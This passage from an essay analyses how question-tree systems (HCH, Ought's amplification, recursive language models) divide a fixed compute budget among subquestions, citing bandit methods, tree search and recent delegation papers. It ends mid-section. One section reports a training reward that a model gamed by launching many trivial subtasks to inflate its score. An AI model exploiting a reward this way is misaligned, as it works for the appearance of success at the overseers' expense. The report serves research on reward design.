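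Shorter answers would reduce the fixed overhead, but they also give the parent less information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) treats message length as a trade-off, since longer messages preserve more useful information but use more budget and limit how many messages a parent can read.

Delegation can still greatly reduce token use on large tasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compared agents that could delegate with single agents, counting only tasks that both solved. On one benchmark, the delegating agents used 196,000 tokens on average and the single agents used 1,029,000. On the easy tasks, however, delegation raised the average from 25,000 to 34,000. Questions near the bottom of a tree are mostly small, so delegating them is least likely to save tokens.

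The thinking itself may also need a minimum budget. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave language models the same mathematics questions with 31 different instructions, such as to be concise or to keep within a word limit. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly always right when it used more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it used fewer. A separate token threshold for each question correctly predicted about 90% or more of the results. That figure somewhat overstates how sharp the thresholds are, because Lee and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same answers used to test them, and a question a model always gets right counts as fitting a threshold of zero.

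When each subquestion needs a minimum number of calls to produce an answer, an equal split can leave all of them with too few. If four subquestions need five calls each and the parent has 12 to allocate, giving each one three calls produces no answers. The parent could get two answers by giving five calls each to two of the subquestions.

*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. It gave language models six problems to solve on one budget, which in the strictest setting was 20% of what the model would have used without a limit. An equal share for GPT-5.5 came to 38 tokens per mathematics problem, 47 per programming problem and 6 per abstract reasoning problem. Almost none of its successful attempts at single problems used so few tokens. When GPT-5.5 divided the budget itself, it solved on average 0.3 to 0.7 problems out of six.

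*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure. The researchers used a program to improve an AI agent's instructions and divided 64 trials equally among four parts of those instructions. Sixteen trials per part were too few for the program to accept any change, so the instructions stayed the same. When the program used 32 trials on only the part about checking and correcting the agent's own actions, success on household tasks in a text-based simulation rose from 64% to 76%.

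With all 64 trials on that part, success reached only 72%. This gain could have been due to chance, because there were only 134 test tasks and the unchanged instructions scored 64% in one run and 66% in another. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but both concentrated runs did better than the equal split.

People can run into the same limit, as in Ought's Relay experiment when reading the notes took up a participant's whole turn.

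### Early questions use up the budget

A worker who asks one question at a time has to set the budget for the first before knowing how much the later ones will need. Suppose the top worker has 20 calls for subquestions about two transit designs. They give 12 to an estimate of construction costs, and the workers below use all 12 on a detailed answer. The estimate shows that one design needs land the city may not be allowed to buy. Settling the legal question would take ten calls, but only eight are left. A rough estimate using four calls might have revealed the same problem.

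*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of this as an ordered knapsack problem. The model gets all the problems at the start but has to answer them in a fixed order, without going back, so any compute it uses on an early problem is unavailable for later ones. A parent in a question tree may have even less information, since some later questions only arise from earlier answers.

Language models are bad at dividing a budget according to importance. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. Models put less effort into later questions, and the correlation between position and effort went from −0.17 in the shortest exams to −0.48 in the longest. Point values had almost no influence on effort. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller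 models gave no reasoning at all to about half the questions. Telling them to plan reduced this to about a third, but they still didn't favour questions worth more points.

Working in order does little harm if the easiest and most valuable questions come first. When Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and made them worth the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first.

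Wang and colleagues found the same tendency, even though they put their six problems in random order. Accuracy was lower on the last problem than on the first in all 12 combinations of model and budget. With the tight budget, the models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would have been about 17%.

In both experiments, a single model wrote out its reasoning for all the problems, and nothing limited how long it worked on the first. A question tree partly guards against this because the parent sets a limit on each subquestion beforehand. The results therefore show only that models may give early problems too much when nobody else sets a limit, not that parents would give too much to their early subquestions.

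Ought suggested answering subquestions only when the final answer needs them, and only in as much detail as it needs. In the transit example, this would favour the rough estimate. But the parent would still have to guess how much compute to keep for the legal question before knowing that question exists.

### Setting a grant before anyone has looked

*TRIAGE* (2026) studies decisions a model makes before trying any of its problems, including which to attempt, in what order, and how much budget each gets. A parent setting a grant is in the same position and often has little to go on except the wording of the question.

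An important subquestion can get too little compute because the parent sets its budget without knowing how hard it is, and the worker who finds out doesn't know how much more the parent could give. For example, the parent might grant two calls to "Does the city own the land along the route?" because it sounds like something to look up. If the land records contradict each other, a reliable answer could take 15. The worker discovers this but can't see that the parent has 30 calls free, or that another branch is using 20 on the colour of the tickets. So the worker replies "probably yes" after two calls, and the parent may conclude that the question was easy.

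*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents predict their own token use on real software problems. Before starting each problem, the agents estimated how many tokens they would use. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's estimates tended to be too low.

Underestimating doesn't necessarily leave a subquestion with too little compute if the parent uses the estimates only as proportions. Estimates of 2, 4 and 6 give the same split as true needs of 4, 8 and 12. The weak correlation between estimates and true needs is more serious, because it means the proportions are often wrong.

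Human experts' time estimates didn't reliably predict token use either. About 11% of the tasks that experts expected to take a person more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Even knowing a task's exact average wouldn't be enough, because the same agent could use very different amounts on the same task. Of four attempts, the one that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. A subquestion given the average number of tokens would therefore sometimes run out by chance.

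Better models alone may not solve this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need. The correlation between agents' ability at the tasks and their awareness of their budgets was only about 0.35.

These results come from agents working on whole tasks, so applying them to question trees is an inference. Subquestions might be easier to judge because they are smaller, or harder because the parent has seen less of the material.

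### A lemma that many branches need

In a comment on Christiano's HCH post, Vaniver imagined a tree of workers trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. The top worker asks for proofs of lemmas A, B and C, and the workers assigned those lemmas ask for proofs of smaller ones. Vaniver pointed out that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because it could be useful in many branches.

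Say four branches could use a lemma that takes six calls to prove. If each proves it separately, 18 of their 24 calls are wasted.

The lemma can also go unproved. If proving it takes six calls and would save four branches four calls each, no worker has a good reason to prove it for their own branch, even though it would save 16 calls in total. This can happen even when all the workers want the same thing, because each sees only their own branch.

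Caching helps with the repeated proofs, because the system can reuse the first one. Ought noted that pointers make caching more powerful. If a worker chose a step without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that step whatever the pointer refers to. Caching matters a great deal when the budget is fixed, because the 18 calls it saves might be enough for a branch that would otherwise get too few. Ought considered it irrelevant to what amplification can achieve in theory, since it only reduces the number of calls.

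But a cache can only supply a proof that has already been computed. The first branch to request the proof must still use six calls to save four, and Ought's description of caching doesn't specify whose budget covers an answer that other branches will reuse.

Suppose four branches need the same lemma, which takes six calls to prove. If the first branch uses its own budget for all six, it may have too little left for its own question. Splitting the calls equally would take only 1.5 from each branch, but it becomes clear which other branches need the lemma only when they request it, and by then the first branch may have finished. A worker above all four branches could spend the calls on the lemma before splitting the question and pass each branch a pointer to it, but only if the worker foresaw that the branches would need it.

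Reuse can also spread a poor answer. If the first worker grants a subquestion two calls and gets a rough answer, three other branches may reuse it, even if they would have granted more calls to get a better one. Storing a separate answer for each budget avoids this, but makes it less likely that a new question will match a stored one. Different wordings of the same question also prevent matches, although Ought suggested that machine learning could recognise when two questions mean the same thing.

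All of this, including Vaniver's thought experiment, is reasoning about how a question tree would behave. How often real trees repeat work is unknown.

### Work that pays off late

A branch that depends on an insight can look like wasted effort until it is almost finished. People sometimes give up on a puzzle, go to bed, and see the solution the next morning. If someone had checked on them the evening before, all their work would have seemed wasted.

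Suppose a parent has 12 calls to divide between two branches. One improves slightly with every call, while the other needs seven calls to find the right way to describe its problem and an eighth to solve it. After three calls each, the first branch has improved three times and the second has returned only a report that it is stuck. Five of the remaining six calls would be enough to finish the second branch, but giving all six to the first seems reasonable from these results.

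Someone who saw only the answers from the 41-player chain in Relay would also have thought that an important subquestion got too little time, although no player had to decide whether to give that time to another branch instead.

Ought's textbook problem is harder still, because rebuilding the concepts from the earlier exercises takes compute before they help with the problem. A concept can therefore get too little compute because its benefit comes late, and also because, as with the shared lemma, much of that benefit may go to other problems in other branches.

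Evidence suggests that AI agents give up too soon. Wang and colleagues gave agents with tools 80% of the budget they would have used without a limit. For four of the six models, the most common reason for missing a solvable problem was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67% of the misses the researchers could explain. The models had solved these problems when working on each one alone, and the budget could have been split in a way that covered them.

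Persisting with a subquestion can also waste compute. In one set of ten-question exams, Fan and colleagues found that the model spent about a third of all its reasoning tokens on questions it got wrong even when it had a large separate budget for each. A branch that needs one more call and a branch that will never succeed may both show no progress, so a short trial won't necessarily distinguish them.

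### Would a larger total fix it?

One remedy is to give the whole tree a larger budget. Ought thought this would have been enough for many of the exam questions its participants left unfinished. A larger budget helps when each subquestion needs a minimum number of calls. In the example with four subquestions that need five calls each, splitting 12 calls equally answers none of them, while splitting 20 answers all four. A larger budget also counteracts dilution, though each extra level of the tree multiplies the budget needed.

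Increasing the total budget works much less well if most of the increase goes to the wrong branch. Suppose an important subquestion needs ten calls but gets only a tenth of the budget, while the other branch needs 18. The total must then be 100 calls, although 28 would be enough with a good split. If the important subquestion gets only what an earlier branch leaves over, and that branch uses everything it receives, no total is large enough.

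*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) raised the output limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens for a Qwen model that had to process many items in one prompt. The extra tokens helped the model finish, making invalid answers much rarer. Among the valid answers, accuracy stayed about the same and still depended strongly on the order of the items. This order effect may come partly from how the model reads a long prompt rather than from how it divides its effort.

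In Wang and colleagues' experiment, raising the budget from 20% to 80% of normal use brought models closer to the best possible split in 23 of 36 comparisons. With little budget, several of the agents missed solvable problems mostly because they spent it on other problems, while with more budget the main reason was that they stopped too early.

Extra budget may also go unused. According to *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100, and its accuracy barely changed.

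Not every failing branch lacks budget. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment on online shopping tasks, the program found nothing to improve even with all 64 trials on one part of the instructions. A parent that saw only the equal split, where each part got 16 trials and nothing changed, would have seen the same result on the shopping tasks and the household tasks.

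## How can a worker find out which subquestion deserves more?

A parent can give each subquestion a few calls, compare the partial answers, and then give more calls to the branches that look best. They can also begin with a meta-question about how to approach the problem. Both methods use calls that could have gone to the subquestions themselves, so they help only if the better split improves the final answer more than those calls would have.

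### Dropping half the options at a time

Researchers have studied probing since the late 1950s as a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Someone has several options, each trial of an option gives a noisy score, and the aim is to find the option with the highest average score. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a simple method for a fixed number of trials, Sequential Halving. It runs in rounds. In each round, every remaining option gets the same number of trials, and the worse half then drops out. With a budget of B trials and K options at the start, a round with S options left gives each of them

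B / (S × log₂ K)

trials, with log₂ K rounded up and the result rounded down. Every round uses about the same share of the budget, so the options that survive get more and more trials.

Suppose a worker has 24 calls and four approaches to proving a mathematical conjecture, only one of which needs to succeed. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the worker splits the calls into two rounds of 12. After each round, the worker scores each approach out of ten for how close it seems to a proof. The scores here are made up.

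| Branch | Calls, round 1 | Score | Calls, round 2 | Score | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | – | – | 3 |

A and B, the two that remain, have had nine calls each, compared with six under an equal split. B overtakes A in the second round, which would have been impossible if the worker had kept only the leader. But suppose D would have produced a complete proof on its eighth call and shown no progress before that. The worker missed the proof because it dropped D after three calls, even though it gave A and B more calls each than D needed.

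Halving suits this example because one successful branch is enough, but it doesn't suit a parent who needs every subanswer. It also favours the branch with the highest score so far rather than the one with the highest marginal value. A nearly finished answer may score highest but have little left to gain.

### How much does the guarantee promise?

Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, state Karnin and colleagues' guarantee. With n trials, the probability that Sequential Halving ends with the wrong option is at most

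3 log₂ K × exp(−n / (8 H₂ log₂ K)).

H₂ measures how hard the choice is. If option i is the i-th best and Δᵢ is the difference between its average score and the best option's, then H₂ is the largest value of i / Δᵢ² among the options other than the best.

If four options succeed in 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% of trials, the second is the hardest to tell from the best. This gives H₂ = 2 / 0.2² = 50, and the bound on the probability of choosing the wrong option after n trials is 6 × exp(−n / 800). With 24 trials the bound is 5.8, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% takes about 3,830 trials.

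Halving may still choose well with few trials, since the bound only covers the worst case. In Karnin and colleagues' experiments, it did better than the best earlier methods and scaled better to large problems. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that on some problems, any method that doesn't know in advance how hard the choice is must use more trials than one that does, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

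The guarantee is close to the best possible only if all the options are equally noisy. When the noise is unequal, Lalitha and colleagues give each option trials in proportion to the variance of its scores. If one of the four branches had three times the variance of each of the others, it would get 6 of the 12 calls in the first round, and the others would get 2 each.

With 50 possible subquestions, 24 calls aren't enough to probe each one once. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases by running halving on random subsets of the options, starting with small subsets. It also shows that if good options are common and any good enough one will do, the number of trials needed may not grow with the number of options. A worker with many similar leads can therefore ignore most of them with little loss, but this doesn't work when only one lead matters.

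### Halving at every level of a tree

Game programs face a problem closer to a question tree, because every move leads to further moves. Many choose a move by running playouts, which are random games continued to the end, and seeing which moves win most often. Cazenave's *Sequential Halving applied to Trees* runs Sequential Halving at each position. At the top position, the program gives each move a share of the playouts. That share becomes the budget for the position after the move, and the program divides it among the replies in the same way, until a share is a single playout.

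When this method, SHOT, returns to a position with more budget, it works out how it would have divided the old and new budgets together, then gives each move only the playouts it is missing. In Cazenave's example, a position with four moves first gets 64 playouts. Each move gets eight, and the best two get 16 more. When the position gets another 128, each move's first-round share of the combined 192 is 24, so the two moves that SHOT had dropped get 16 more each. One of them, which had won six of its first eight playouts, now has 21 wins out of 24 and takes the lead.

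Under the same rule, branch D would reach its proof if the worker's parent added 40 calls. The total would be 64 and the first-round share would be eight, so C and D would each get five more calls.

Cazenave tested SHOT at Nogo, a variant of Go in which the first player to capture loses. The opponent was UCT, the standard method, which chooses a move for one playout at a time. It picks the move with the highest value of

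v + C √(ln N / n),

where v is the move's average result, n is the number of playouts the move has had, N is the number its position has had, and C is a constant that the user has to tune. The second term favours moves that UCT has rarely tried. With equal thinking time, SHOT won 67% to 76% of games on a 9 × 9 board and 84% to 100% on a 19 × 19 board.

SHOT's advantage in these results came from speed. It took less than half as long as UCT to run 100,000 playouts. When both methods had the same number of playouts, UCT with its best constant won 51% of games on the small board and 67% on the large one. The comparison with equal playouts is the relevant one for question trees, where the calls use far more compute than the bookkeeping. It suggests that a parent may do better by choosing top-ups one at a time, although halving lets many calls run in parallel.

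Pepels, Cazenave and colleagues combine the two methods in *Minimizing Simple and Cumulative Regret in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Their program uses halving near the top of the tree and switches to UCT wherever a position's budget falls below a set limit, because UCT had chosen better in earlier experiments when trials were few. Most workers in a question tree are near the bottom and have few calls, so halving would mainly help those near the top.

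Pepels and colleagues also point out that SHOT needs to know the total number of playouts in advance. This is a smaller problem in a question tree, where each worker knows their budget, though a top-up can change that budget. *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Sagers, Winands and Soemers, 2024) describes a version that doesn't need a fixed budget.

### Branches that show nothing at first

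The bandit guarantee assumes that an option's early trials are as informative as its later ones. This is often false for a partial answer, as with branch D. Jamieson and Talwalkar studied a similar problem in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), where people train a machine learning model with many settings and want to stop the bad runs early. Each run's error eventually settles, but nobody knows how quickly, so no amount of probing can rule a run out for certain, because it might still improve.

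Halving can nevertheless find the best run if the budget is large enough. Jamieson and Talwalkar compared a budget guaranteed to be enough for halving with the least that an equal split might need. In their example, with n runs whose final errors are evenly spaced, the two budgets are roughly in the ratio 4 log₂ n to n. For 100 runs, halving's budget is little more than a quarter of the equal split's. For 16 runs the budgets are equal, and for four runs halving's is twice as large. Halving may work with less, but its proven advantage depends on having many options, and most workers ask only a few subquestions. In an experiment with 100 settings for a classifier, halving reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as an equal split.

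If every branch might show nothing before its eighth call, an equal split is safer. With a budget of 32, it gives all four branches eight calls each. Halving needs a budget of 64 to do the same, because it uses only half its budget in the first round.

With a fixed budget, a worker can give many branches a short trial or a few branches a long one. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this choice by running halving several times, each with a different number of options and a different minimum trial length. It found good settings for machine-learning models 5 to 30 times as fast as popular alternatives.

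A worker with 48 calls could similarly use 24 on halving as before, then give 12 each to two branches picked at random, without dropping either early. Branch D would have an even chance of being picked. If the early calls were enough to judge every branch, though, the second 24 calls would mostly be wasted.

### Scoring a partial answer

In Nogo, the rules determine who won each playout, so the scores for different moves are comparable and take no extra work to produce. Partial answers don't come with scores, so someone has to decide whether "the land records contradict each other" is more promising than "construction will cost between $80 million and $120 million".

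Judging also uses part of the budget. In the 24-call example, the worker judges four partial answers after the first round and two after the second. If each judgement takes one call, 18 calls are left for the branches. Each branch gets two calls in the first round and each survivor gets four more, which leaves two calls unused. An equal split needs only four judgements, all at the end, and gives each branch five calls. A surviving branch therefore gets six calls under halving, against five under an equal split, compared with nine against six when judgements aren't counted.

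The parent can't simply choose every top-up one at a time, as UCT does, because checking the scores before each choice takes time. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, the methods that checked the scores after every step needed the fewest training steps, but halving took less time overall because it checked less often.

The same difficulty arises when language models explore several lines of reasoning on one problem. In *LLMs Improving LLMs* (2026), a controller can start, extend, probe or drop a line of reasoning, and it sees the line's current answer only by probing. Qu's method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) first rules out impossible steps, then ranks the rest and checks more carefully where the ranking is uncertain. On a set of mathematics problems, it used 44% fewer checks than standard methods and got more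 answers right. A parent could likewise skip checks whose result is fairly clear in advance, or start from their own guesses about each branch. In *Sequential Halving Using Scores*, Fabiano and Cazenave adapt halving to combine such guesses with trial results.

Checks that use less compute don't help if the scores are misleading. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that drops low-scoring lines of reasoning and uses the freed compute to start new lines from the best partial ones. According to the paper, correct solutions to hard problems are very rare, and plausible wrong ones easily swamp them. If a wrong approach looks convincing after three calls, probing takes budget away from the right one.

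### Asking how to approach the question

A worker can also start with a meta-question that Ought described, "What approach should we take to #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the original question. The answer is another pointer, #2, and the worker asks someone to carry out #2 on #1. The worker may not need to read the approach. In one of Ought's examples, the original question is how many dimes would fill a bathtub. The worker requests several approaches, gets a list of five, and asks for the result of applying each one.

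Ought expected that more budget for the meta-question could radically change how the tree tackles the original question. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and each call can do one arithmetic operation. With one call for planning, a worker may suggest adding the numbers one at a time, which takes 999 calls. With ten calls, workers may try some small cases and notice that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n × (n + 1) / 2, which takes three calls to calculate. A parent with 24 calls couldn't finish the first approach however it split them, but it could finish the second with calls to spare. Probing can't produce this improvement, because it only chooses among subquestions the worker has already thought of.

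A meta-question might also save branch D. The worker could use one call to ask how many calls each branch will need to show whether it is working. If the answer is eight for D and fewer for the rest, the worker can give D eight of the remaining 23 calls and the other three branches five each. This works only if someone can predict how many calls D will need, and AI agents were poor at forecasting their own token use on software problems.

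### How much to spend on deciding

The worker now has to choose a budget for the meta-question. They could ask how much compute to use for planning, but that question needs a budget too, and so does any question about how to set it. Ought saw a benefit in going up a second level, since a better way of looking for approaches could lead to better approaches. However, each level leaves less compute for answering the original question. A finite budget ends the regress because every question uses at least one call, but there may be nothing left by then.

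A simple way to stop earlier is to reserve a fixed share for each level. The worker could keep half the budget for the work, use half of the remainder for planning, half of what is left for planning the planning, and so on. With 24 calls, the levels get 12, 6, 3 and 1. The work always gets half the budget, but ten calls of planning is far too many for a question with an obvious approach.

The worker could instead stop planning when another planning call would add less than the shadow price of compute, which is the improvement a call would bring if used elsewhere. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this rule to separate problems. Suppose a call used elsewhere would improve the answer by half a point, and a better plan could improve it by at most two points. Planning is then worth no more than four calls. But estimating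 how much a better plan could add is itself a kind of planning, so the worker has to guess quickly to avoid restarting the regress.

Guesses can improve if the tree records how earlier ones turned out. Ought suggested something similar for paying contributors. The system would occasionally investigate in depth what a contribution was worth, and learn to predict the results from signals that take less work to obtain. Workers could likewise investigate a few budget decisions at length, and a model trained on their results could predict the rest. Each decision would then take little compute, but the predictions might be poor for questions unlike those investigated.

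Sequential Halving avoids the regress because its formula sets every grant, so the worker decides only the scores. The formula can do this because it doesn't take the content of the problem into account.

Planning may also be too large a task for the trees that need it. Ought saw this danger in any system that reasons about its own computations. If trees start to go wrong beyond 1,000 calls, and it takes 5,000 calls to find out where a tree of that size wasted its budget, the investigation is likely to go wrong too. Ought considered both sizes empirical questions.

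The problem is worst in meta-execution, where workers never choose their own next step. Each choice instead takes a whole tree of calls. If each tree takes ten calls, a budget of 24 covers two steps. Ought decided it would be easier to get a basic system working first.

### Switching between asking and solving

One critic of HCH argues that some problems remain out of reach however large the budget is, because people solve hard problems by switching constantly between asking and solving, using each answer to decide what to ask next. If each worker has an hour, they can ask a question, read the answer and think about it perhaps ten times. A larger budget can improve those answers until they are all correct, but it doesn't give the worker time to ask more questions.

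In the critic's model, each answer increases the worker's understanding by a fraction c, so t answers multiply it by

(1 + c)^t.

If c is 0.5, ten answers multiply it by about 58. A person who works on the problem alone for years has no subtree to help them, so suppose each question they ask themselves adds only a thousandth as much, or 0.05%. They catch up after about 8,100 questions, which takes a little over 11 hours at five seconds each, and then pull ahead. These numbers are invented, and real progress is much less regular, but the example shows that many small steps can eventually beat a few large ones.

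The worker could start by asking a meta-question, such as what the ten best questions to ask are. The critic thinks that answering it would be about as hard as solving the problem, because a good fifth question usually depends on the answers to the first four. The worker could ask for advice again later, but would then have to explain everything they had learned so far.

The best reply is that the hour limits each person, so others can continue work on the question. After ten exchanges, the worker can write down what they know and ask a new worker to continue. Ought preferred recursion to a simple sequence of workers partly because recursion can easily imitate a sequence. Six workers in a row could have 60 exchanges, and a larger budget would allow a longer chain. In the critic's model, each worker multiplies the understanding they start with by 58, so the chain makes progress as long as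 the notes preserve more than a fifty-eighth of the worker's understanding at each handover.

How well this works depends on the notes. Text is a poor way to pass on a skill that people learn from many examples, and reading the notes can take up a whole turn, as in Relay. If each new worker needs 50 minutes of their hour to catch up, they have time for only one or two exchanges. It would then take about six new workers to match the first worker's number of exchanges, and they would spend five hours of the budget reading.

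## How well do language models divide work among their own subcalls?

Language models that call themselves are the closest running systems to question trees. Researchers can run thousands of these trees and count every call, which Ought couldn't do with human participants. But most of these systems limit the depth of the tree or the number of steps each worker may take, rather than letting the parent grant each subquestion a compute budget.

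*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for texts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python program and gives the top model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The top model then writes code to search the text, split it and call a model on the pieces. Like Ought's pointers, the variable lets the top model pass on text without reading it.

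The command for asking a subquestion takes the question and some text, but no budget. The experimenters set only a maximum depth. With a maximum of 0, the top model can write code but can't make subcalls. With a maximum of 1, it can call an ordinary model, and with a higher maximum, it can call copies of itself that write code and make their own calls. The depth limit doesn't cap the total number of calls, because one line of code can start a loop of thousands. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of rapidly growing subcall costs to future work. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* runs its experiments with a finite number of iterations, which eventually stops a run, but a parent still can't give one subtask a larger budget than another.

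### Ten calls or a thousand

One of the tests, OOLONG, gives the model a long list of trivia questions. The model might have to say whether more of them ask for a number or for a description. The questions aren't labeled, so the model or its subcalls have to classify nearly every one. On a list of 3,182 questions, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that used a separate call for each line. It got the right answer, but Zhang and colleagues thought it could have done so with far fewer calls. GPT-5 typically makes about ten calls on a task like this.

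Its successful runs on OOLONG averaged about 500 calls, many more than GPT-5's. But GPT-5 made the most calls of any model on a different test, which hides the evidence for each answer in a few of 1,000 documents, so neither model makes more calls on every task. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, tended to make more calls on the runs it got wrong. The extra calls may not have caused the failures, since a hard task could lead to both.

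Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks, so the experimenters added a warning to its instructions. They advised the model to put about 200,000 characters into each call, but gave the example of splitting 1,000 lines into groups of five, for 200 calls. For one task's list of 794 lines and about 77,000 characters, the character target would have required one call, and groups of five would have required 159. The model chose batches of 100 lines, which takes eight calls.

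That run still returned a wrong answer. The task was to list all pairs of users whose questions met a certain condition. After the eight calls, the model's code had assembled a complete list, and the model only had to return it. Instead it checked the list, rebuilt it several times with new subcalls, and returned a different answer. The run cost $1.12. Grants for the subquestions wouldn't have prevented this, because each batch of calls was reasonable on its own and the waste came from the top worker's decision to start again. A cap on the whole run would have limited the waste, and might have improved the answer if the program had returned the stored list when the budget ran out.

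The median run of the recursive system cost less than the median run of the plain model, but a few very long runs, in which the model struggled to find an answer, made its average cost higher than the plain model's. For GPT-5 at depth 2, the average cost on OOLONG was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. A cap at several times the median cost would not affect typical runs but would stop the expensive ones, including any that were about to succeed.

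### Does a deeper tree help?

The effect of depth depended on the model. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of the tests, finding pairs of users and answering questions about a large codebase.

| Model and test | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
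| Qwen3-Coder, code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

On the pairs test, GPT-5 improved with each level of depth, while its cost stayed between 33 and 39 cents from depth 1 onwards. On code, Qwen3-Coder's cost rose from 18 cents at depth 0 to $1.65 at depth 3, and it did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming mistakes. Qwen3-Coder often makes syntax errors, and at greater depths its copies write faulty code too. But on the document search, the same model's score rose from 44.7 to 68.0 between depths 1 and 2. The pairs test has only 20 questions, so small differences there mean little.

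Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 0% alone, 42.1% with one level of recursion and 33.7% with two. The 0% is misleading because Wang found that the model had reached the right answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. Much of the gain from recursion may therefore come from better formatting. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% alone to 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two.

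Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. The drop from 42.1% to 33.7% is less than two questions and could easily be chance. Kimi's first drop, about five questions, is harder to attribute to chance.

Wang also used a much simpler task, finding a number hidden in a long text. Without recursion, DeepSeek always found the number, in 3.6 seconds on average. With one level of recursion it took 89.3 seconds and found 85% of the numbers, and with two levels it took 344.5 seconds and found 70%. In one run with two levels, DeepSeek stopped using the text. When asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, it listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

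These times don't measure compute. From one level to two, the time nearly quadrupled while the number of tokens fell from 25,200 to 20,100, partly because some runs crashed early and others waited on one call after another. One OOLONG run took more than twelve minutes to produce fewer than 12,000 tokens because the model kept making calls to check answers it already had. That run would have used little of a token budget, but a time limit would have stopped it.

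How a model splits a problem can matter as much as whether it is allowed to split the problem at all. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 problems built from subproblems that depend on one another. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with subcalls, and 65.6% with subcalls and hints about how to break the problems down. On the mathematics problems, subcalls without hints reduced its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%. This supports Ought's view that a good answer to "What approach should we take?" can be worth a lot. But people wrote these hints in advance, so the model spent none of its budget on finding them.

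### Training a model to delegate

Models can learn to use subcalls better. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from Qwen3-Coder's recursive runs. Its scores on the main tests rose by a median of 28%, and its runs became more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains every worker in the tree by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

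A worker's reward is

(its own success) + λ × (the share of its direct subtasks that succeed),

where success lies between 0 and 1 and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating. If λ is 0.4 and a worker succeeds after three of its four subtasks succeed, it gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

Basing the bonus on a share rather than a count is important. With a count, the same worker would get 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 and could add 4 to its reward by launching ten trivial subtasks. When the researchers tried a count, the number of subtasks grew out of control, and the success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps. Training remained stable with the share.

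Neither version of the reward accounts for how much compute the model uses. A worker that succeeds with 50 subcalls gets the same reward as one that succeeds with five, as long as the same share of subtasks succeeds. Fixed limits on depth and on the number of steps each agent can take restrain the model instead. In two of the three main experiments, λ was 0, so the model had no direct incentive to delegate either.

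The reward also doesn't depend on how much a subtask's answer helps the parent, so a worker gets the same reward for solving an unnecessary subtask as for solving a crucial one. The researchers also tried giving every worker the top worker's reward, which does depend on the final answer. The success rate on a set of crafting problems was then 79%, compared with 89% with the original reward. With a single result for the whole tree, the model gets little information about which worker helped.

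In one experiment, the rewards discouraged waste. Another model judged the subtasks in a web research test, with instructions to fail any agent that delegated nearly its whole goal without doing useful work, the failure Vaniver described in HCH.

The trained model seems to have learned when deeper delegation is useful. It used deeper trees for harder crafting problems and usually a single level for long transcripts, where it is natural to split the text just once. In web research, its trees averaged 2.9 levels on questions that a single agent also solved and 4 on questions that only the recursive agent solved.

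### Fewer tokens or more?

Delegation greatly reduced token use on the crafting problems and greatly increased it on the others. The table shows thousands of tokens per task, counting only tasks where both agents had some success.

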